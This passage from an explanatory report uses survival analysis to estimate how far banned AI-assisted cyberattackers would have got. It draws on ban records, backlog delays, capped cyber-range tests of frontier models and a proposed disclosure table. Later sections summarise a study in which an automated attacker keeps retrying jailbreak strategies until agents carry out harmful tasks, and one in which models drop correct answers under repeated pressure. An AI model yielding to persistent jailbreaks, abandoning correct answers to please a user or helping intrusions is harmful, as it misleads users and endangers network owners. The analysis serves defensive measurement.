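This problem affects the 832 accounts less, because Guru and colleagues selected them for detail, not novelty. But the sample still includes only accounts that one company detected and acted against. Maschmeyer and colleagues showed that commercial reports left out many threats by comparing them with attacks that independent researchers had recorded. They don't treat the independent reports as representative either, because those researchers deliberately look for attacks on civil society. Comparing two selected samples can reveal that one is missing cases, but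 it doesn't give the true share.

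## Data that could decide between the readings

Evidence from outside the records of banned accounts could narrow the range of estimates. Records from victims and other AI companies would show whether banned attackers continue their attacks after the ban. Accidental delays in enforcement would show what attackers do when a ban comes late. Tests with a fixed stopping point would show how far an AI model can get when nobody intervenes.

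### Following attackers after a ban

The lower bound on how far attackers would get without bans assumes that no banned attacker would have got any further. A linkage study would test this by matching each banned account to records held elsewhere, mainly victims' incident investigations and other AI companies' logs. Analysts could use internet addresses, malware or targets to make the matches.

In the invented table of 1,000 accounts, 120 attackers reached lateral movement, and the company banned 740 who had not. Suppose investigators' records link 60 of the 740 to lateral movement in the three months after their bans. The true number is probably higher, because many victims never notice an intrusion or never call in an investigator. The 120 attackers whose lateral movement is in the company's logs provide a way to estimate the share of cases the linkage misses. If 30 of them appear in the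 investigators' records, the linkage finds about a quarter of cases, so the 60 matches represent about 240 attackers. Adding these to the 120 gives 360 of 1,000 attackers, or 36%, who reached lateral movement.

This assumes that investigators are equally likely to find both groups. They may not be, because the company could have warned victims it saw in its logs but not victims of intrusions after a ban, which it can't see. If investigators found only 15% of the later intrusions, the 60 matches would represent 400 attackers, and the total would be 52%. False matches would make the estimate too high. If 15 of the 60 matches were wrong, the total would fall from 36% to 30%.

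Other AI companies' logs could also show when an attack really began, but they would miss attackers who switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model available in June 2026, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so some banned attackers may lose little by switching. Victims' investigations could still find attackers who switch.

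Even a perfect linkage would not show how far attackers would have got with uninterrupted access, because a ban may set an attacker back by days or frighten them into stopping. If 240 of the 740 carry on to lateral movement, 480 might have done so without a ban, or only the same 240. As long as a ban never helps an attacker, for example by pushing them towards a better tool, 36% is a lower bound for progression without bans. That is much tighter than the earlier lower bound of 12%, but the upper bound is still 86%.

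Analysts can also start from the victims. If investigators find signs that attackers used a company's model in 100 intrusions, the company can check how many of those attackers it ever banned, and whether the ones it missed worked differently. This would test whether banned accounts resemble other malicious accounts, though it would leave out attackers who gave up before getting inside a network.

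### Delays unrelated to the attacker

A company may ban one attacker later than another for reasons unrelated to either of them, such as a backlog of reviews. Statisticians call this kind of variation an instrument. Researchers can use it to test the independent-censoring assumption, because it shows what attackers do with more time when the company would normally have banned them sooner.

In this invented example, filters flag 200 accounts during preparation in normal weeks and another 200 during a backlog. The company either bans a flagged account the same day or leaves it open for at least ten days.

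| | Normal weeks | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts left open for ten days | 10% | 60% |
| Attackers who move laterally through the account in that time | 4% | 19% |

Let Z be 1 for accounts flagged during the backlog, D be 1 for accounts left open, and Y be 1 if the attacker moves laterally through the account within ten days. The estimate is

(Pr[Y = 1 | Z = 1] − Pr[Y = 1 | Z = 0])/(Pr[D = 1 | Z = 1] − Pr[D = 1 | Z = 0]) = (0.19 − 0.04)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30.

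The backlog raised the share of accounts left open by 50 percentage points, and the share of attackers who moved laterally rose by 15 points. So an estimated 30% of the attackers who kept their accounts only because of the backlog moved laterally, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 41%. If a weaker backlog raised the share left open from 10% to only 20%, the interval would run from below zero to about 67%, even if the estimate were still 30%.

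The estimate is valid only if the backlog delays many bans and never causes a ban that would not otherwise have happened. Attackers flagged during the backlog must also have the same prospects as those flagged in normal weeks, and the backlog must affect their progress only by keeping their accounts open. A backlog over Christmas would be a poor instrument, because victims' security teams are also short-staffed then. So would one caused by a wave of attacks on a newly discovered software flaw, since those attackers have an easier way in. A backlog caused by a fault in the company's review software would be better. The analyst can check whether attackers in the two periods had similar skill grades and tools, but can't rule out every other difference.

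The 30% also doesn't apply to everyone, because even during the backlog the company banned 40% of flagged accounts the same day. If reviewers dealt with the most alarming cases first, the most dangerous attackers are in that 40%, and the instrument provides no information about them.

When a company changes its detection rules, it can run the new rules over old logs and find accounts that it would have banned on day 3 but that stayed open until day 20. The logs then show 17 days of activity after the hypothetical ban. This puts no new victims at risk, because the delay has already happened. But a company may write a new rule in response to a serious attack, as Anthropic improved its classifiers after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The analyst should leave out the attack that prompted the rule, because the company chose that attack knowing how far it had got.

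A company could create a nearly ideal instrument by choosing at random which known attackers to leave alone for ten days. But if 30% of them moved laterally, leaving 200 accounts open would mean knowingly letting about 60 attackers spread through victims' networks. Unlike patients in a medical trial, the victims would not have agreed to the experiment or known about it. Random selection is easier to defend if the company already has more alarms than its reviewers can handle and can't tell which are most urgent, because some accounts would have to wait anyway.

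Researchers can randomise more freely when AI agents are doing harmless work. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, estimate how many steps an agent needs to complete a task when there is too little money to let every run finish. If a user stops a run early, the researchers randomly choose whether to continue it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. They then weight the continued runs to represent the others. Analysts can use the same weighting for bans, but they have to estimate the probabilities, while the researchers here set them.

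After banning an attacker who used a coding agent, an AI company could try something similar by letting the model continue the attack in a simulated network, which would put no victim at risk. But the attacker would no longer be giving instructions, and the simulated network would differ from the real one.

### Simulated attacks with a fixed limit

In a simulated attack, researchers can decide in advance when to stop, so the stopping point doesn't depend on how well the attack is going. AISI's best-known simulation, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

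*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed five runs for each of five models, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run. An attack still unfinished at the limit is right-censored, but the censoring is independent by design because every run has the same limit.

The limit still hides what a model would have done with more tokens. To see whether a model was still improving, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

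g = (y(100) − y(50))/log<sub>10</sub>(2),

where y(m) is the average percentage of steps completed after m million tokens. A model that went from 50% to 53% between 50 and 100 million tokens would have a g of about 10, meaning ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a value below 1 as levelling off. Three of the five models were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

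Later tests used ten runs per model. The May 2026 results below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder network with stronger security and no planted attack route. The exact counts for that network come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

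| Network | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| | The two best closed models, not named | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the May results don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

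GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate to 92%, although the model might well have finished. Leaving it out is harmless here, but if faults were common, leaving out interrupted runs would make the model look faster than it is, because long runs are more likely to hit a fault. The Kaplan-Meier estimator avoids this bias by keeping each interrupted run in the risk set until its fault.

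One possible reason only 54 of the 832 banned accounts used AI for lateral movement is that models were not much help inside a network. These results show that this is no longer true of the best models. But Anthropic banned those accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, and no model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, so the limits of the models at the time may explain part of the low count.

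The tests can't show how far human attackers would get. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody watches the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. The model starts inside the network in both tests, so they largely skip the stages in which Anthropic banned many attackers.

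A human attacker also decides whether to continue and whom to attack. Suppose a model completes 60% of its attacks. If half of all attackers lose interest before the model finishes, regardless of how well it is doing, only 30% succeed. If instead each attacker tries three similar networks, with independent results, 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, succeed against at least one. A human can also help a model that is stuck. AISI notes that when a model stalls, the results don't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for that step or can't sustain a long plan. An experienced attacker might be able to help with either problem.

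Testing on more networks would make the results less dependent on one design. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has eight simulated networks with 156 machines in total and gives each AI system three runs at each preset step limit, but the researchers still choose the targets.

### Survival analysis of repeated prompting

Attackers often have to ask a model several times before it helps, and researchers have also used survival analysis to study this. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that tries to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks. It used 176 prompts, made by wording each of 44 tasks four ways. For each prompt, it tried up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, stopping at the first success. In the survival analysis, the event is that first success, time is the number of strategies tried, and a prompt is censored if all ten strategies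 fail.

They summarise the results by adding up the share of prompts that have succeeded after each strategy:

D(1) + D(2) + ... + D(10).

The total is 5 if half of the prompts succeed on the first strategy and the rest never do, but 0.5 if the same half succeed only on the tenth. A simple success rate would be 50% in both cases.

The stopping point made a large difference. The model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 on how fully the agent carried out the harmful task when given a single request, 67.8 with up to five strategies and 72.7 with up to ten. A platform that banned users after one suspicious request would have little record of what persistent attackers could achieve. But the study's attacker was automated, so neither discouragement nor a ban could stop it, and the study doesn't show how many people would keep trying.

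Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long models keep giving a correct answer under pressure. They asked nine models 700 questions and followed each correct answer with up to eight messages designed to make the model change it, 36,951 turns in total. The event is the first wrong answer, and conversations still correct after the eighth message are censored.

An abrupt change between one message and the next sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer, but a large total amount of change over the conversation seemed to lower it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. Another possible reason is that a conversation can accumulate a lot of change only if the model keeps answering correctly, so the less robust cases have already dropped out.

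### A table that a company could publish

An AI company could release much of the data analysts need without describing individual accounts. This illustration groups the 1,000 invented accounts by the time since the attacker entered each stage and by the reason for the ban.

| Stage and period | At risk at the start | Advanced | Banned by automated rule | Banned after investigation | Banned after outside tip | Inactive | Still in the stage at the end |
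|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, week 1 | 1,000 | 240 | 300 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 380 |
| Preparation, later | 380 | 160 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Initial access, week 1 | 400 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Initial access, later | 160 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The company would have to count malicious accounts that it never banned, including those it recognised only after they had gone quiet. It would have to publish its rule for classing an account as inactive, and not count a request for a tool alone as an advance. A real table would need another column for accounts still active when the company copied the data. To protect individuals, the company could merge cells with fewer than ten accounts. Publishing only twice a year, using broad time periods, would make it harder for attackers to learn how quickly particular rules catch them.

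The totals are the same as before, so progression with bans is still 12%. But the periods change the estimate without bans. The analyst no longer has to assume that the ratio of advancing to giving up is constant throughout a stage, only that the rates of advancing, giving up and being banned keep the same proportions within each period. If a share G of attackers is still in the stage at the end of a period, and bans make up a fraction b of all exits, the share still there without bans would have been

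G<sup>1 − b</sup>.

In the first week of preparation, G is 0.38 and b is 340/620, so without bans about 65% of attackers would still have been preparing at the end of the week. About 30% would have advanced, because six attackers advanced for each one who became inactive. In the later period, 160 advanced for every 60 who became inactive, so another 47% would have advanced, for a total of 77%. The same calculation gives 63% for the move from initial access to lateral movement. Overall progression without bans is therefore 0.77 × 0.63, or about 48%, compared with 60% when the table was not divided into periods.

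Knowing why accounts were banned also narrows the range. Automated rules account for 440 of the 740 bans. If the timing of those bans is unrelated to how far the attackers would have got, only the other 300 bans remain in doubt. The range then runs from 21%, if none of those 300 attackers would have reached lateral movement, to 76%, if all of them would have. Without the reasons for the bans, it runs from 12% to 86%. The company could support the assumption about timing by explaining what triggers the automated rules.
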